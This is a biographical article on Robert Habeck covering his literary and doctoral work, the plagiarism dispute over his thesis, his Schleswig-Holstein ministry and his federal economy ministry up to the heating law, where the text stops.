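# Robert Habeck: from philosophy and fiction to German vice-chancellor and economy minister

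## How did a literary scholar and novelist come to enter politics?

Robert Habeck, born in Lübeck in 1969, is a German writer and a former politician of the Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen), an ecological party. From December 2021 to May 2025 he was Germany's vice-chancellor and minister for economic affairs and climate action. He came to party politics fairly late, belonging to no party until 2002. Before then he completed a doctorate in literature, translated English poetry and wrote fiction with his wife, Andrea Paluch.

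His offices, as the Bundeskanzler website's official CV gives them up to his time as minister, with the later dates added, were these:

| Years | Office |
|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | Chair of the Greens in the district of Schleswig-Flensburg |
| 2004–2009 | Chair of the Greens in the state of Schleswig-Holstein |
| 2009–2012 | Leader of the Green group in the state parliament |
| 2012–2018 | Deputy Minister-President of Schleswig-Holstein and minister for energy transition, agriculture and environment |
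| 2018–2022 | Co-leader of the federal Greens, with Annalena Baerbock |
| 2021–2025 | Member of the Bundestag, the federal parliament |
| 2021–2025 | Vice-chancellor and federal economy minister |
| 2024–2025 | The Greens' candidate for chancellor |

### States, coalitions and the Greens

Germany is a federation of 16 states (Länder), each with its own parliament and a government under a Minister-President. The states run schools and police and carry out much of the country's environmental law. Their governments also vote on federal legislation in a separate chamber, the Bundesrat. A politician can therefore gain years of governing experience without sitting in the federal parliament. Habeck did so in Schleswig-Holstein, the northernmost state, which borders Denmark.

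Both levels use proportional representation, and a single party seldom wins a majority, so parties negotiate coalitions after an election. In the federal government, the largest partner normally supplies the chancellor, and the second-largest by custom supplies the vice-chancellor, who deputises for the chancellor. Habeck served in a coalition of the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats, a pro-market liberal party. Germans called it the traffic-light coalition after the parties' colours (red, green and yellow). It collapsed in November 2024.

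The Greens grew out of the anti-nuclear, peace and environmental movements and became a federal party in 1980. In 1993 they merged with Alliance 90, which came from the civil rights movement in East Germany. The party has had two wings since its early years. The Realos are willing to compromise to govern, while the left wing puts more weight on the party's programme and on social justice. In the 1980s the left's most radical members, the "Fundis", opposed joining governments at all. That argument was largely settled by the time Habeck joined, as the Greens had been in federal government with the Social Democrats since 1998. He belongs to the Realos.

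### Studies and the thesis

Habeck began studying German, philosophy and philology at Freiburg im Breisgau in 1991. He then studied humanities at Roskilde in Denmark, followed by literary studies and philosophy at Hamburg, where he received his master's degree in 1996. From October 1996 to September 1998, his doctoral work was supported by a City of Hamburg scholarship for young academics and artists. The university awarded him the doctorate in 2000, and his thesis appeared as a book in 2001.

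In that thesis, *Die Natur der Literatur*, Habeck (2001) uses "nature" to mean essence. The subtitle translates roughly as "on the grounding of literary aestheticity in genre theory". The German National Library files the book under genre theory, German, lyric poetry and interpretation, with no keywords about landscape, animals or the environment. The main title is easy to misread, and some short biographies wrongly describe the thesis as a study of how literature depicts nature.

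In the book, Habeck asks what makes a text literary and looks for the answer in the theory of genres. Other answers rely on subject matter or on the story being invented, though plenty of literature fails both tests, or on convention, so that a text is literary because readers, critics and publishers treat it as such. Poetics has long divided literature into epic, lyric and drama. G. W. F. Hegel, whose lectures on aesthetics are among the thesis's main sources, gave this division a philosophical basis. In his account, epic sets out an objective world, lyric expresses an inner life, and drama joins the two in action. If genres are basic ways in which language can present something, and not only labels for sorting books, an account of genre can also explain what sets literary language apart.

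*Die 543 Zitierfehler von Robert Habeck*, a page-by-page list of citation errors, also shows the order in which Habeck's thesis takes up its subjects. Stefan Weber, an Austrian media scholar and professional plagiarism investigator, published the list in 2025. The early pages of the thesis deal with the condition of literary studies in an age of new media. They discuss Marshall McLuhan, Siegfried J. Schmidt, who theorised literature as a social system, and Jacques Derrida and Paul de Man, the philosopher and the critic most closely tied to deconstruction. Plato on imitation follows, then a long stretch on Hegel from about page 50. After page 77 the main author is Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that language shapes thought and does not merely transmit it. J. G. Hamann, who criticised Kant for treating reason as if it were independent of language, comes after page 116.

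Habeck's thesis occasionally refers to nature in the everyday sense. He cites a work on nature and aesthetics three times between pages 103 and 127, and he also mentions physico-theology, the eighteenth-century attempt to find evidence of God in the natural world. But these are philosophical references within an argument about language and form, not early signs of a future Green environment minister.

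### The plagiarism dispute

The thesis became a political issue a quarter of a century later. In August 2024 Weber called it a "Wissenschaftssimulation", a simulation of scholarship, in a blog post preserved in *Schlagwort-Archive*. On 10 February 2025, thirteen days before the federal election in which Habeck was standing for chancellor, Weber published a list of 128 passages. In *Archiv des Monats* (2025) he sorts them into plagiarism of sources, quotations and text.

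Weber chiefly alleges that Habeck cited dozens of works he had not consulted, and to a lesser extent that he copied other authors' prose. In the practice Weber describes, a doctoral student finds a line of Humboldt in a modern scholar's book, copies the line and its page reference, and cites only Humboldt. Readers then assume that the student worked from the original, and the modern scholar gets no credit for finding the passage. An investigator can sometimes detect this when the student also copies a mistake in the reference. On page 111, for instance, Habeck cites one volume of the standard edition of Humboldt for a quotation whose wording fits a passage in another volume much better. Weber thinks Habeck copied the wrong reference from a secondary work, which also mentions the better-fitting passage.

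Plagiarism Today's *Germany's Green Party Chancellor Candidate Accused of Plagiarism* reported on a sample of the entries, read in machine translation. Some did not prove that Habeck had relied on a secondary source, but others contained copied text or shared errors that strongly suggested it. The site added that respondents to a 2013 survey by Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-detection software, rated this kind of fault the least serious, and some doubted that it was a problem at all. At least part of the allegation therefore seems to be factually correct, and the dispute is mostly about how serious it is.

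Weber later listed 543 citation errors, but most of them have nothing to do with plagiarism, so the list is weaker evidence than its total suggests. Some are minor, such as a missing hyphen in the title of McLuhan's *Die Gutenberg-Galaxis* and a misspelt surname. Others are much more embarrassing in a book about how literary language works. Habeck added a word to a quotation from Schmidt without marking the change. By Weber's count, he also made seven mistakes in a single quotation from Hamann, which he repeated on the next page with a wrong page number.

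The University of Hamburg had examined the thesis before Weber's list appeared and found no scientific misconduct. In the English version that Plagiarism Today quotes, Habeck had violated the standards of good practice "neither intentionally nor grossly negligently". This rules out deceit and gross carelessness, but the thesis could still contain many careless references. Weber disputes the finding and argues that 543 errors go beyond slight negligence. After he published the 128 passages, the university said it would review the thesis again, according to Brussels Signal's *German vice chancellor accused of plagiarising large part of doctoral thesis* (2025), an article unfriendly to Habeck.

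Before Weber published his allegations, Habeck released a video in which he denied plagiarism and pointed to the university's finding. The headline on Tobias Schulze's report in the Berlin daily taz therefore called him faster than his hunter. According to Weber, Habeck conceded only "inaccuracies in the footnotes". Weber complained that the press had dismissed his allegations before anyone could read them. He also accused two journalists of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* of passing Habeck an excerpt that Weber had sent them in January.

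Weber timed his accusation deliberately, writing that such cases attract attention only before elections. Plagiarism Today called the affair a weaponisation of plagiarism and noted that he had also targeted Baerbock before the 2021 election. Party bias is harder to establish, because in the month he first attacked Habeck's thesis, Weber also reported Mario Voigt, the Christian Democrats' leading candidate in Thuringia, to the university at Chemnitz for plagiarism in his doctorate. German politicians have reason to fear these accusations, since the conservative minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg resigned in 2011 over copied passages in his thesis on constitutional law.

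### Translations and novels

Habeck began translating English poetry into German with Paluch while he was still working on his doctorate. They translated poems by Roger McGough, one of the Liverpool poets who became popular in the 1960s, and *Birthday Letters* (1998), a sequence in which Ted Hughes addresses his first wife, the poet Sylvia Plath. The couple corresponded with Hughes, who died in October 1998. Translating lyric poetry was close to the subject of Habeck's thesis, and it earned him money some years before an academic post in the same field would have.

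According to his official CV, Habeck worked as a freelance writer from 2000 to 2009. During those years he and Paluch published six novels, along with children's books, always under both names. *Hauke Haiens Tod* ("The Death of Hauke Haien", 2001) takes its hero from *Der Schimmelreiter* ("The Rider on the White Horse"), Theodor Storm's 1888 novella, which many Germans read at school. Storm's Hauke Haien is a gifted but unloved dikemaster on the North Frisian coast who forces a new kind of dike on a suspicious village and dies in a storm flood with his wife and daughter. In Habeck and Paluch's novel, the daughter survives and returns years later to learn how her father died.

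The dikemaster is the closest the early fiction comes to a portrait of a politician. He holds public office and is right about the engineering, but he cannot win his neighbours' support. Storm invented the character, and the couple wrote their book before Habeck had joined a party, though readers who know what happened to his heating law in 2023 will probably see a parallel.

The later novels are set further from home. *Der Schrei der Hyänen* ("The Cry of the Hyenas", 2004) goes back to German South-West Africa, now Namibia, and the colonial war against the Herero. *Zwei Wege in den Sommer* ("Two Ways into Summer", 2006), for younger readers, follows friends who travel north by different routes.

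Critics returned to these books once Habeck, one of their authors, was in government. Walter Grünzweig, who teaches American and comparative literature at TU Dortmund University, wrote about him as a literary politician in *Beyond thalassophobia* (fear of the sea), in the European Review of Books. Grünzweig credits Habeck with more than twenty books, across fiction, drama, criticism and non-fiction, and considers it extraordinary that such an author should become second-in-command of a powerful European state. He calls it "tempting" to search the fiction for Green political futures and the literary criticism for similar clues, but is wary of doing so. He also asks what kind of newness Habeck is promising.

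The caution seems right, if only because Paluch co-wrote the fiction. Any political programme drawn from the novels would be as much hers as Habeck's.

### A cycle path and a district chair

By his own account, Habeck entered politics because he wanted a cycle path. He and Paluch were living with their children in the countryside near Flensburg, and in 2002 he took the matter to the local Greens and joined them. He has told the story often, and it suits him because it presents him as a man who joined for a practical purpose, with no thought of a career. He wrote at more length about himself and politics in *Wer wagt, beginnt* (2016).

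The dates neither confirm nor contradict the motive, but they show how quickly Habeck rose. He became chair of the Greens in Schleswig-Flensburg in the year he joined. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the Greens were weak in this farming area and a small district party will often give the chair to whoever is willing to do the work. In 2004, after two years as a member, he became chair of the whole state party, which is harder to explain by a shortage of volunteers.

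Habeck led the Greens in Schleswig-Holstein for five years, mostly in opposition. The party had governed the state with the Social Democrats since 1996, but in March 2005 the state parliament failed in four ballots to re-elect the Minister-President, Heide Simonis, and the Social Democrats formed a government with the Christian Democrats instead. Habeck had no seat in that parliament, and he kept publishing fiction while he led the party, with new novels in 2005, 2006 and 2007. From 2008 he also led the Green group in the district council of Schleswig-Flensburg. In 2009 he won a seat in the state parliament, became leader of the Green group there, and gave up freelance writing.

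## How did he govern in Schleswig-Holstein and lead the federal Greens?

Habeck spent his first three years in the state parliament in opposition to a government of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, which had a one-seat majority. In 2010 the state's constitutional court struck down the election law that had produced that majority and ordered an early election for 2012. After that election, the Greens entered government with the Social Democrats and the South Schleswig Voters' Association (SSW), the party of the Danish and Frisian minorities. This coalition also had a one-seat majority.

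| State election | Greens | Christian Democrats | Social Democrats | Government that followed | Habeck's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 12.4% | 31.5% | 25.4% | Christian Democrats, Free Democrats | Leader of the Green group |
| 2012 | 13.2% | 30.8% | 30.4% | Social Democrats, Greens, SSW | Deputy Minister-President and minister |
| 2017 | 12.9% | 32.0% | 27.3% | Christian Democrats, Greens, Free Democrats | Deputy Minister-President and minister |

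The Green share hardly moved in Schleswig-Holstein in 2017, which was an achievement given the party's results elsewhere that year. It fell to 4.0% in Saarland in March and to 6.4% in North Rhine-Westphalia a week after the Schleswig-Holstein vote. The finance minister, Monika Heinold, led the Green list, and Habeck was not on the ballot. He kept his ministry under the new Christian Democratic Minister-President, Daniel Günther.

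The 2012 coalition had promised a "new style of politics". The opposition Pirate Party quoted the phrase in the Schleswig-Holstein Landtag's *Umsetzung der im Koalitionsvertrag festgeschriebenen Maßnahmen durch die Landesregierung* (2017), a list of questions about which promises the government had kept.

### Turbines, power lines and reactors

Habeck's ministry covered energy, farming, the environment and nuclear safety, so he had to deal with many of the state's disputes. DW's *German election* (2025), a profile from his later campaign for chancellor, reports that he was known as an easygoing pragmatist who listened to conservative farmers. But in 2013 farmers protested against his stricter rules for the hedgerows between their fields. The coalition also passed a law that year against ploughing up permanent grassland.

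Wind generation in the state nearly doubled from 2012 to 2016, according to DW. Installed capacity on land grew from about 3.5 gigawatts to more than 6. Habeck can claim only part of the credit, since federal law guaranteed wind farms a price for their electricity and the previous government had begun the regional plans that opened more land to turbines. In January 2015 the state's higher administrative court voided two of these plans, partly because planners had excluded some places only because the local council or residents did not want turbines there, which the court did not accept as a planning reason. The ruling was awkward for a government that hoped to expand wind power by consent. The coalition suspended new permits, with exceptions, while it drew up new plans, and construction had fallen steeply by the time Habeck left.

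Schleswig-Holstein's grid could not carry all the electricity its wind turbines could produce. In 2015 network operators had wind farms cut their output by nearly three terawatt-hours, for which the owners could claim close to €300 million in compensation. The main remedy was a new high-voltage line of about 140 kilometres along the west coast, from Brunsbüttel to the Danish border. Habeck's ministry and the grid company TenneT held public meetings about the route before the formal planning procedure began, while residents could still influence it. Construction started in 2015, but the northern end was unfinished when he left office in 2018.

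Schleswig-Holstein also had three nuclear power stations. Brunsbüttel and Krümmel lost their operating licences in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, while Brokdorf ran until the end of 2021. The operator Vattenfall applied to decommission Brunsbüttel in November 2012, but the ministry did not grant the permit until December 2018, some months after Habeck left. Meanwhile, inspectors found badly rusted drums of radioactive waste in the vaults under the plant, and Vattenfall had to recover them.

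Habeck's boldest step on nuclear policy was his offer in 2013 to store some of Germany's high-level waste at Brunsbüttel, in his own state, although he opposed nuclear power. Germany had to take the waste back from reprocessing plants in Britain and France, and Lower Saxony refused to accept more of it at Gorleben, a site that protesters had fought over for decades. Few of his colleagues elsewhere were keen to make similar offers, but his helped the federal government and the states agree on a new search for a permanent repository. The casks could not go to Brunsbüttel because a court cancelled the store's licence in June 2013.

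### The mussel agreement

The clearest example of how Habeck worked is a dispute over blue mussels in the Wadden Sea, the tidal flats along the North Sea coast. The state's part is a national park, but mussel farming continued there. Fishers dredge young "seed" mussels from wild beds or catch larvae on nets, then spread them over plots on the seabed that stay under water at low tide. They dredge up the grown mussels after at least two years.

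Conservation groups thought this had no place in a national park. Schutzstation Wattenmeer's *Muschelkompromiss im Wattenmeer* (2015), a conservation society's account for its members, puts the decline of the natural beds at more than 90% and attributes it mainly to the fishery. Rainer Borcherding, in another article in the same issue, is less sure of the cause and points to growing numbers of shrimp, which eat young mussels. The society had gone to court several times and won a ban on importing seed mussels from the Irish Sea. The fishers wanted to keep their grounds and be sure they could still use them in ten years.

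Habeck had taken a side on mussel fishing before he became minister. Two of his Green colleagues, Voß and Fritzen, pointed out in a parliamentary question (*Muschelfischereiprogramm*, 2011) that the state's mussel fishing programme was due to expire in 2016 and that the government before his already planned to extend it by ten years. Under his leadership, the Green group proposed amendments that would have required any such programme to have the national park administration's consent and to be checked against European conservation rules (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag). As minister he could have pressed for the same requirements by law, but he instead opened confidential talks, which lasted eighteen months. At an earlier meeting of the park's advisory board, he had praised the board for always finding a compromise and said that he wanted to protect the Wadden Sea together with the people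 on the coast (Nationalpark Wattenmeer, 2013).

On 13 July 2015 Habeck reached an agreement on mussel farming in the Schleswig-Holstein Wadden Sea National Park with the mussel fishers' association and five conservation groups, including WWF Germany (Land Schleswig-Holstein, *Eckpunktevereinbarung zur Miesmuschelkulturwirtschaft im Nationalpark Schleswig-Holsteinisches Wattenmeer*, 2015). The fishers gave up four of the park's eight large tidal basins and accepted a limit of 1,700 hectares for their plots. They also agreed that the park administration would receive data from their boats' recorders at the same time as the fisheries authority.

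In return, the mussel fishers got a planned term of 15 years and a promise that if new conservation rules restricted fishing in the four open basins, the state would give them an equal area elsewhere or, at a ratio of ten to one, more room for plots. The conservation groups dropped their demand for a complete end to fishing on wild mussels. They also had to accept up to 250 hectares of seed-collecting installations, which they disliked for spoiling the view. All parties promised not to challenge the resulting permits in court, provided an assessment found the fishery compatible with European habitat law.

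The parties left out the question of seed mussel imports, which had stopped by then, and recorded that nobody gave up a legal opinion by signing. They only had to agree on what would happen in the water, which was probably easier than agreeing on who had been right. The ministry also promised to invite everyone to a yearly meeting.

In October 2016 the Marine Stewardship Council, an international body that certifies sustainable fisheries, gave the fishery its label on condition that it kept to the agreement. The ministry's announcement, Schutzstation Wattenmeer's *Schleswig-holsteinische Miesmuschelfischer erhalten MSC-Zertifizierung. Umweltminister Habeck überreicht das blaue Siegel* (2016), puts the area open to mussel fishing at about 12% of the park, down from just over half. It also reports that the plots shrank by 600 hectares, from 2,300 to 1,700, twice the 300 hectares that the conservationists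 had reported to their members. Peter Ewaldsen, for the fishers, spoke of give and take after decades of squabbling, and Hans-Ulrich Rösner of WWF said the fishery was at last compatible with the park. None of this shows that the wild beds recovered, and Schutzstation Wattenmeer warned that warmer water and the invasive Pacific oyster could prevent it.

Habeck had some advantages here that a mediator cannot count on. The old programme was expiring, the conservationists had shown that they could win in court, and one association could speak for the fishers. Later talks on shrimp fishing in the same waters ended without a result in 2025, according to n-tv's *WWF legt Plan mit fischereifreien Zonen für SH vor* (2026).

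### The political books

Habeck set out the thinking behind this style before he became a minister. In *Patriotismus: Ein linkes Plädoyer* ("Patriotism: a left-wing plea", 2010), he argues that patriotism is useful and that the left has ceded it to the right. In his view, people will pay for reforms that benefit strangers only if they feel part of a common undertaking. His patriotism is therefore an attachment to a society its citizens can shape, and has nothing to do with descent. Opponents have preferred to quote his statement that he always found love of the fatherland sickening, which describes the attitude he held at the start of the argument.

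Habeck's 2016 memoir, *Wer wagt, beginnt*, covers his dealings as a minister with farmers, fishers and opponents of power lines, and defends compromise as a way of getting things done. *Wer wir sein könnten* ("Who we could be", 2018) is about political language. Habeck argues that words influence what people can imagine doing, and he objects to terms such as "asylum tourism", which presents refugees as holidaymakers before any debate has started. The idea is close to Humboldt's view of language, a subject of Habeck's doctoral thesis. A few months later he broke his own rule about careful wording when he said in a video for the Thuringian election that the Greens would try to make Thuringia a free and democratic state, which implied that it was not one already. He closed his Twitter and Facebook accounts in January 2019.

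In *Von hier an anders* ("Differently from here on", 2021), Habeck argues that progress provokes so much resistance because it also produces losers. When more people go to university, for example, those who don't go lose standing, and a party of graduates easily overlooks this. He wants the Greens to seek allies outside their milieu and to stop judging how individuals live.

Habeck connects these ideas to climate policy through freedom. He argues that a hotter climate will narrow people's choices, and that the longer a country waits, the harsher the restrictions it will need, so early action protects freedom. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in spring 2021, when it found that the national climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not settle who should bear the burden now.

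It also had a tactical use. In 2013 the Greens had proposed a weekly meat-free day in canteens, opponents called them the party of prohibition, and they won only 8.4% in that year's federal election. Habeck wanted to persuade people and leave their private habits alone. But he never ruled out binding rules for industry or farming, and rules for producers are hard to keep separate from bans for households, as became clear with the heating law in 2023.

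The party's left distrusted parts of this. Many Greens associate the word patriotism with nationalism, and in 2016 the party's youth wing in Rhineland-Palatinate asked football fans to put their German flags away. In May 2021 Habeck said during a visit to Ukraine that it was hard to deny the country defensive weapons. Jürgen Trittin, a former federal minister from the left wing, objected that this contradicted the party's policy against exporting arms to war zones.

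Others found him weak on detail. In a television interview in September 2019, he criticised a higher tax allowance for commuters as an incentive to drive, apparently unaware that rail passengers receive it too. The complaint fits his time as party leader better than his time as state minister, when he signed an agreement detailed enough to specify areas in hectares. DW notes that his habit of quoting great thinkers in discussions dazzles some listeners and exasperates others.

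### From 75 votes short to party leader

Habeck first tried to move to federal politics in 2017, when Green members chose two lead candidates for that year's election. Katrin Göring-Eckardt was the only woman standing and was certain of one place. Cem Özdemir, the party's co-leader, won the other with 12,204 votes to Habeck's 12,129, and Anton Hofreiter of the left wing came third with 8,886. Habeck was a minister from a small state running against two well-known federal politicians, so losing by 75 votes was close to a success, and it made him an obvious candidate when Özdemir gave up the party leadership.

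The Greens distrusted concentrated power, and their statutes did not allow a party leader to be a minister at the same time. Habeck would stand for leader only if he could first finish his work in Kiel, the state capital. In January 2018 delegates in Hanover changed the rule to allow an eight-month transition, then elected him with 81% of the vote. Annalena Baerbock, a member of the Bundestag from Brandenburg, won the other leadership post against Anja Piel of the left wing. Both winners were Realos, although the party had usually given each wing one of the two posts. Habeck left the ministry at the end of August.

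The pair avoided the public rivalry of earlier leaderships and sought voters beyond the party's base. Habeck called his summer tour of 2018 "Des Glückes Unterpfand", a phrase from the national anthem that reflected the argument of his 2010 book. Over the next two years the leadership also guided the party towards a new basic programme, its first since 2002. Delegates adopted it online in November 2020 under a title taken from the first article of the German constitution, on the duty to respect and protect human dignity. They made limiting warming to 1.5 degrees the programme's yardstick and, with Habeck's support, replaced the old demand for nationwide referendums with citizens' assemblies. They also included an unconditional basic income as a guiding idea, against the leadership's wishes.

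In the European election of May 2019 the Greens came second with 20.5%, almost double their share in 2014. Ska Keller and Sven Giegold headed the list, and the school strikes had made climate change, the party's main issue, the main subject of the campaign. The two party leaders can take credit for keeping the party united enough to benefit from that attention.

That success led the Greens to consider naming a candidate for chancellor for the first time. Habeck and Baerbock decided between themselves who it would be, and on 19 April 2021 he announced that she would run. According to DW, he was applauded for standing aside, but a few days later he told the weekly *Die Zeit* that there was nothing he had wanted more than to serve the republic as chancellor. The party's equality rules gave a woman first claim to the candidacy, and Baerbock wanted to run.

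For a few weeks the Greens led some national polls. Then Baerbock had to correct her CV, she reported extra income late to the Bundestag, and critics found copied passages in her new book. Throughout the campaign, interviewers asked Habeck whether he would have been the better candidate. In September the party won 14.8%, which a partial rerun in Berlin later reduced to 14.7%. It was the Greens' best result in a federal election, but far below their hopes in the spring. Habeck won the constituency of Flensburg – Schleswig from the Christian Democrats and entered the Bundestag for the first time.

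## What did he do as economy minister?

Habeck took over the ministry for economic affairs and climate action on 8 December 2021, eleven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. He had planned to spend the term on wind turbines, solar panels and heating, but he spent most of 2022 looking for gas.

### Gas without Russia

In 2021 Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports. Gas heated roughly half of German homes, and industry used it as both fuel and raw material. Germany had no terminal of its own for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is cooled so that ships can carry it. Russia's Gazprom controlled the country's largest gas store, at Rehden in Lower Saxony, and had let it run almost empty. By mid-March 2022 Germany's gas stores overall were about a quarter full.

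Two days before the invasion, Habeck's ministry withdrew an assessment required to license the new Nord Stream 2 pipeline. But he opposed an immediate embargo on Russian gas, warning of mass unemployment and poverty. Nine economists, among them Rüdiger Bachmann, estimated in March that a full stop to Russian energy imports would cost between 0.5% and 3% of GDP, a painful but bearable loss. Mass unemployment did not follow when the gas stopped in September. That fits the economists' estimate better than Habeck's warning, though by then Germany had had the summer to fill its gas stores.

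In April the ministry put Gazprom's German subsidiary under state trusteeship, and a new law required gas storage operators to fill their facilities to 90% by 1 November. Gazprom cut deliveries through Nord Stream 1, the main direct pipeline from Russia, to 40% of capacity in mid-June. On 23 June Habeck declared the second of three alert levels in the national gas emergency plan. Gazprom cut deliveries to 20% in late July. It blamed the reductions on a missing turbine, an explanation Habeck called a pretext. Gazprom shut the pipeline for maintenance at the end of August and never reopened it, and explosions wrecked it on 26 September.

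Habeck went to Qatar in March to look for other suppliers, and a photograph of him bowing to a minister there drew much mockery in Germany. A contract followed in November for up to two million tonnes of LNG a year from 2026, about 3% of German gas consumption. Norway was a far more important supplier, providing a third of Germany's gas imports in 2022, while Russia's share fell to 22%.

The first German LNG terminal, a ship moored at Wilhelmshaven, opened on 17 December 2022. Builders had finished the pier in under 200 days because a law passed that summer let authorities skip environmental impact assessments for such projects and shortened the court process. Germany's gas stores had already reached 100% in mid-November, so the terminal did little for the first winter. Environmental groups argued that the government was planning far more LNG capacity than Germany needed. Residents of the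 island of Rügen fought a terminal at Mukran, which Habeck defended in the Bundestag in July 2023.

To fill the stores, a company acting for the state bought gas at almost any price, which contributed to a wholesale peak above €300 per megawatt-hour in late August, more than ten times the usual level before 2021. Gas consumption in 2022 was 14% below the average of the previous four years, with industry down 15% and households and small businesses down 12%. High prices and a mild autumn probably explain more of the drop than the government's savings rules, such as a limit of 19 degrees in public offices.

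Habeck also brought coal plants back from reserve to save gas, a step he called bitter. Coal's share of German electricity rose from 30% in 2021 to 33% in 2022. In October 2022 he agreed with the energy company RWE that it would stop burning lignite in the Rhineland in 2030, eight years early, but would run two old units until 2024 and dig up the hamlet of Lützerath. Many young climate activists who had voted Green never forgave him for the destruction of Lützerath.

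His worst mistake of that year was the gas levy. Importers such as Uniper, Gazprom's biggest German customer, had to replace missing Russian gas at market prices while supplying their own customers at the old prices. From October, all gas users were to cover most of the loss through a charge of 2.419 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year would have paid about €480 before tax. It then emerged that profitable companies could claim the money too, and Habeck promised to change the rules. On 21 September the government agreed to nationalise Uniper, which meant customers would be subsidising a state-owned company. The coalition dropped the levy on 29 September, two days before it was due to start, and replaced it with a price cap on 80% of a household's usual consumption, paid for from a €200 billion fund. The cap ended early because of the Constitutional Court's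 budget ruling in November 2023.

### The last three reactors

Germany's last three nuclear plants, Isar 2, Neckarwestheim 2 and Emsland, supplied about 6% of the country's electricity in 2022. A 2011 law passed under Angela Merkel's government required them to close by the end of 2022. On 7 March that year, Habeck's economy ministry and the environment ministry, also led by a Green, advised against keeping them open.

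They argued that the reactors would do little to save gas, since Germany used most of its gas for heat and industry. The fuel rods were nearly spent, and new ones would take a year or more to arrive. The operators had also skipped a full safety review due in 2019 because closure was so near, and they wanted the state to carry the risk of an extension.

Critics answered that the nuclear plants were running safely, produced little carbon dioxide and would hold down electricity prices, and that it was odd to close them while restarting coal plants. The inspection body TÜV Süd saw no safety objection to running Isar 2 for longer. The critics' case was strong on climate grounds but weaker as an answer to the gas shortage, because much of the power the reactors replaced came from coal.

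In September 2022, after grid operators had tested how the system would cope with a bad winter, Habeck proposed keeping the two southern plants in reserve until April. The operator of Isar 2 objected that a reactor in that condition was not suited to being switched on and off. The Free Democrats wanted all three plants to run until 2024. Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended the dispute on 17 October by using his power to overrule ministers and deciding that all three would run until 15 April 2023 and then close.

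The nuclear plants closed on that date. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, moved to let them run until the end of 2024 to prepare for the next winter. The Free Democrats voted with their coalition partners against the motion, which failed with 397 votes against, according to *Laufzeitverlängerung der Kernkraftwerke*, a page on the vote by the transparency group Abgeordnetenwatch.

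The dispute returned in April 2024, when the magazine *Cicero* published internal papers it had obtained by suing the ministry. The magazine accused Habeck of misleading the public and his officials of suppressing expert advice. In one memo from early March 2022, specialists in his ministry saw advantages in running the plants into the following spring. The ministry replied that the memo had gone to the state secretary, Patrick Graichen, and had not reached Habeck. A Bundestag committee of inquiry questioned Habeck in January 2025, and its members disagreed along party lines about what the evidence meant.

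The papers show that the ministry's public advice in March 2022 was firmer than the views of some of its experts, but not that Habeck knew this and lied. The government later did roughly what the memo had suggested and ran the plants through the winter on their existing fuel.

### Wind and solar

The renewables laws of July 2022 got much less attention and will probably last longer. They raised the 2030 target for renewable electricity from 65% to 80% of consumption. They also declared renewable energy to be in the "overriding public interest", so an authority weighing a wind farm against, say, the view from a listed building would normally have to favour the wind farm.

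Another law required the states to set aside 2% of Germany's land for wind turbines by the end of 2032. A state that misses its target loses much of its power to keep turbines off other land. Habeck knew the problem from the voided wind plans in Schleswig-Holstein.

Renewables covered about 42% of electricity consumption in 2021, 54% in 2024 (his last full year in office) and about 55% in 2025. Part of the rise came from falling consumption, which increases the share even when renewable generation stays the same. Solar power grew faster than planned, but onshore wind did not. Authorities approved a record number of wind turbines in 2024, many of which will start running only after his time in office. To reach 80% by 2030, the share would have to rise by five percentage points a year.

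### The heating law

The coalition had agreed in 2021 that every newly installed heating system should run on at least 65% renewable energy from 2025, and after the invasion it brought the date forward to 2024. The rule came under the Buildings Energy Act, which has set standards for heating and insulation since 2020, according to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Rheinland-Pfalz. A heat pump easily meets the 65% requirement because it draws most of its heat from the air or the ground. A connection to a suitable district heating network also meets it, but an ordinary gas boiler does not.

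On 28 February 2023 the tabloid *Bild* reported on an early draft from Habeck's ministry under headlines about a ban on oil and gas heating. Habeck accused people inside the coalition of leaking it for tactical advantage. The draft let owners keep and repair a working boiler, but the ministry had not yet settled the subsidies, so for several weeks people knew about the obligation but not what help they would get. *Bild* called the plan the "Heiz-Hammer" (heating hammer). The journalist Büüsker (2026) describes the campaign against it as a joint effort by *Bild*, the Christian Democrats and CSU, the far-right AfD and even parts of the Free Democrats, who were in the government.

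The cabinet approved the bill on 19 April, but the finance minister, the Free Democrat Christian Lindner, formally stated that he expected parliament to change it. Within days Habeck had a second problem. Graichen, the state secretary behind the bill and much of Habeck's other energy policy, had helped choose the new head of the German Energy Agency, a state-owned body, without disclosing that the candidate had been his best man. Habeck at first kept him on. An internal review then found that Graichen had approved a project proposal worth about €600,000 from the Berlin branch of the environmental group BUND, where his sister sat on the board. Habeck called this one mistake too many and removed him on 17 May, the day the government sent the heating bill to the Bundestag.

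The coalition then rewrote the bill in a hurry. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Preliminary injunction as to legislative proceedings concerning the Act to Amend* (2023) sets out the timetable. On 13 June, two days before the bill's first reading, the three parliamentary groups published two pages of "guidelines" for changing it. On 30 June the ministry sent the committee a 94-page comparison of the old and new text. Experts were to comment on it on Monday 3 July, and the final vote was set for Friday 7 July.

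Thomas Heilmann, a Christian Democrat, complained to the court that no member could digest all this in time. On 5 July the judges ruled five to two to stop the vote. They found that whether the coalition had violated his rights was still an open question, and that a delay would do less damage than a vote he had no proper chance to prepare for. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reports that the court has since heard his main case.

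The amended law was a good deal softer. Deutscher Bundestag (2023), the parliament's report on the final debate, lists the main changes:

- The 65% rule would apply from 2024 only to new buildings. For existing ones it would wait for the local authority's heating plan, due by mid-2026 in cities with more than 100,000 people and by mid-2028 elsewhere.
- Owners could still install a gas or oil boiler in the meantime, after taking advice, but it would have to burn 15% green fuel from 2029, 30% from 2035 and 60% from 2040.
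- Landlords could pass on 10% of the cost of modernisation to tenants, up to 50 cents per square metre.
- Wood and pellet heating got easier terms, and an exemption for elderly owners disappeared.

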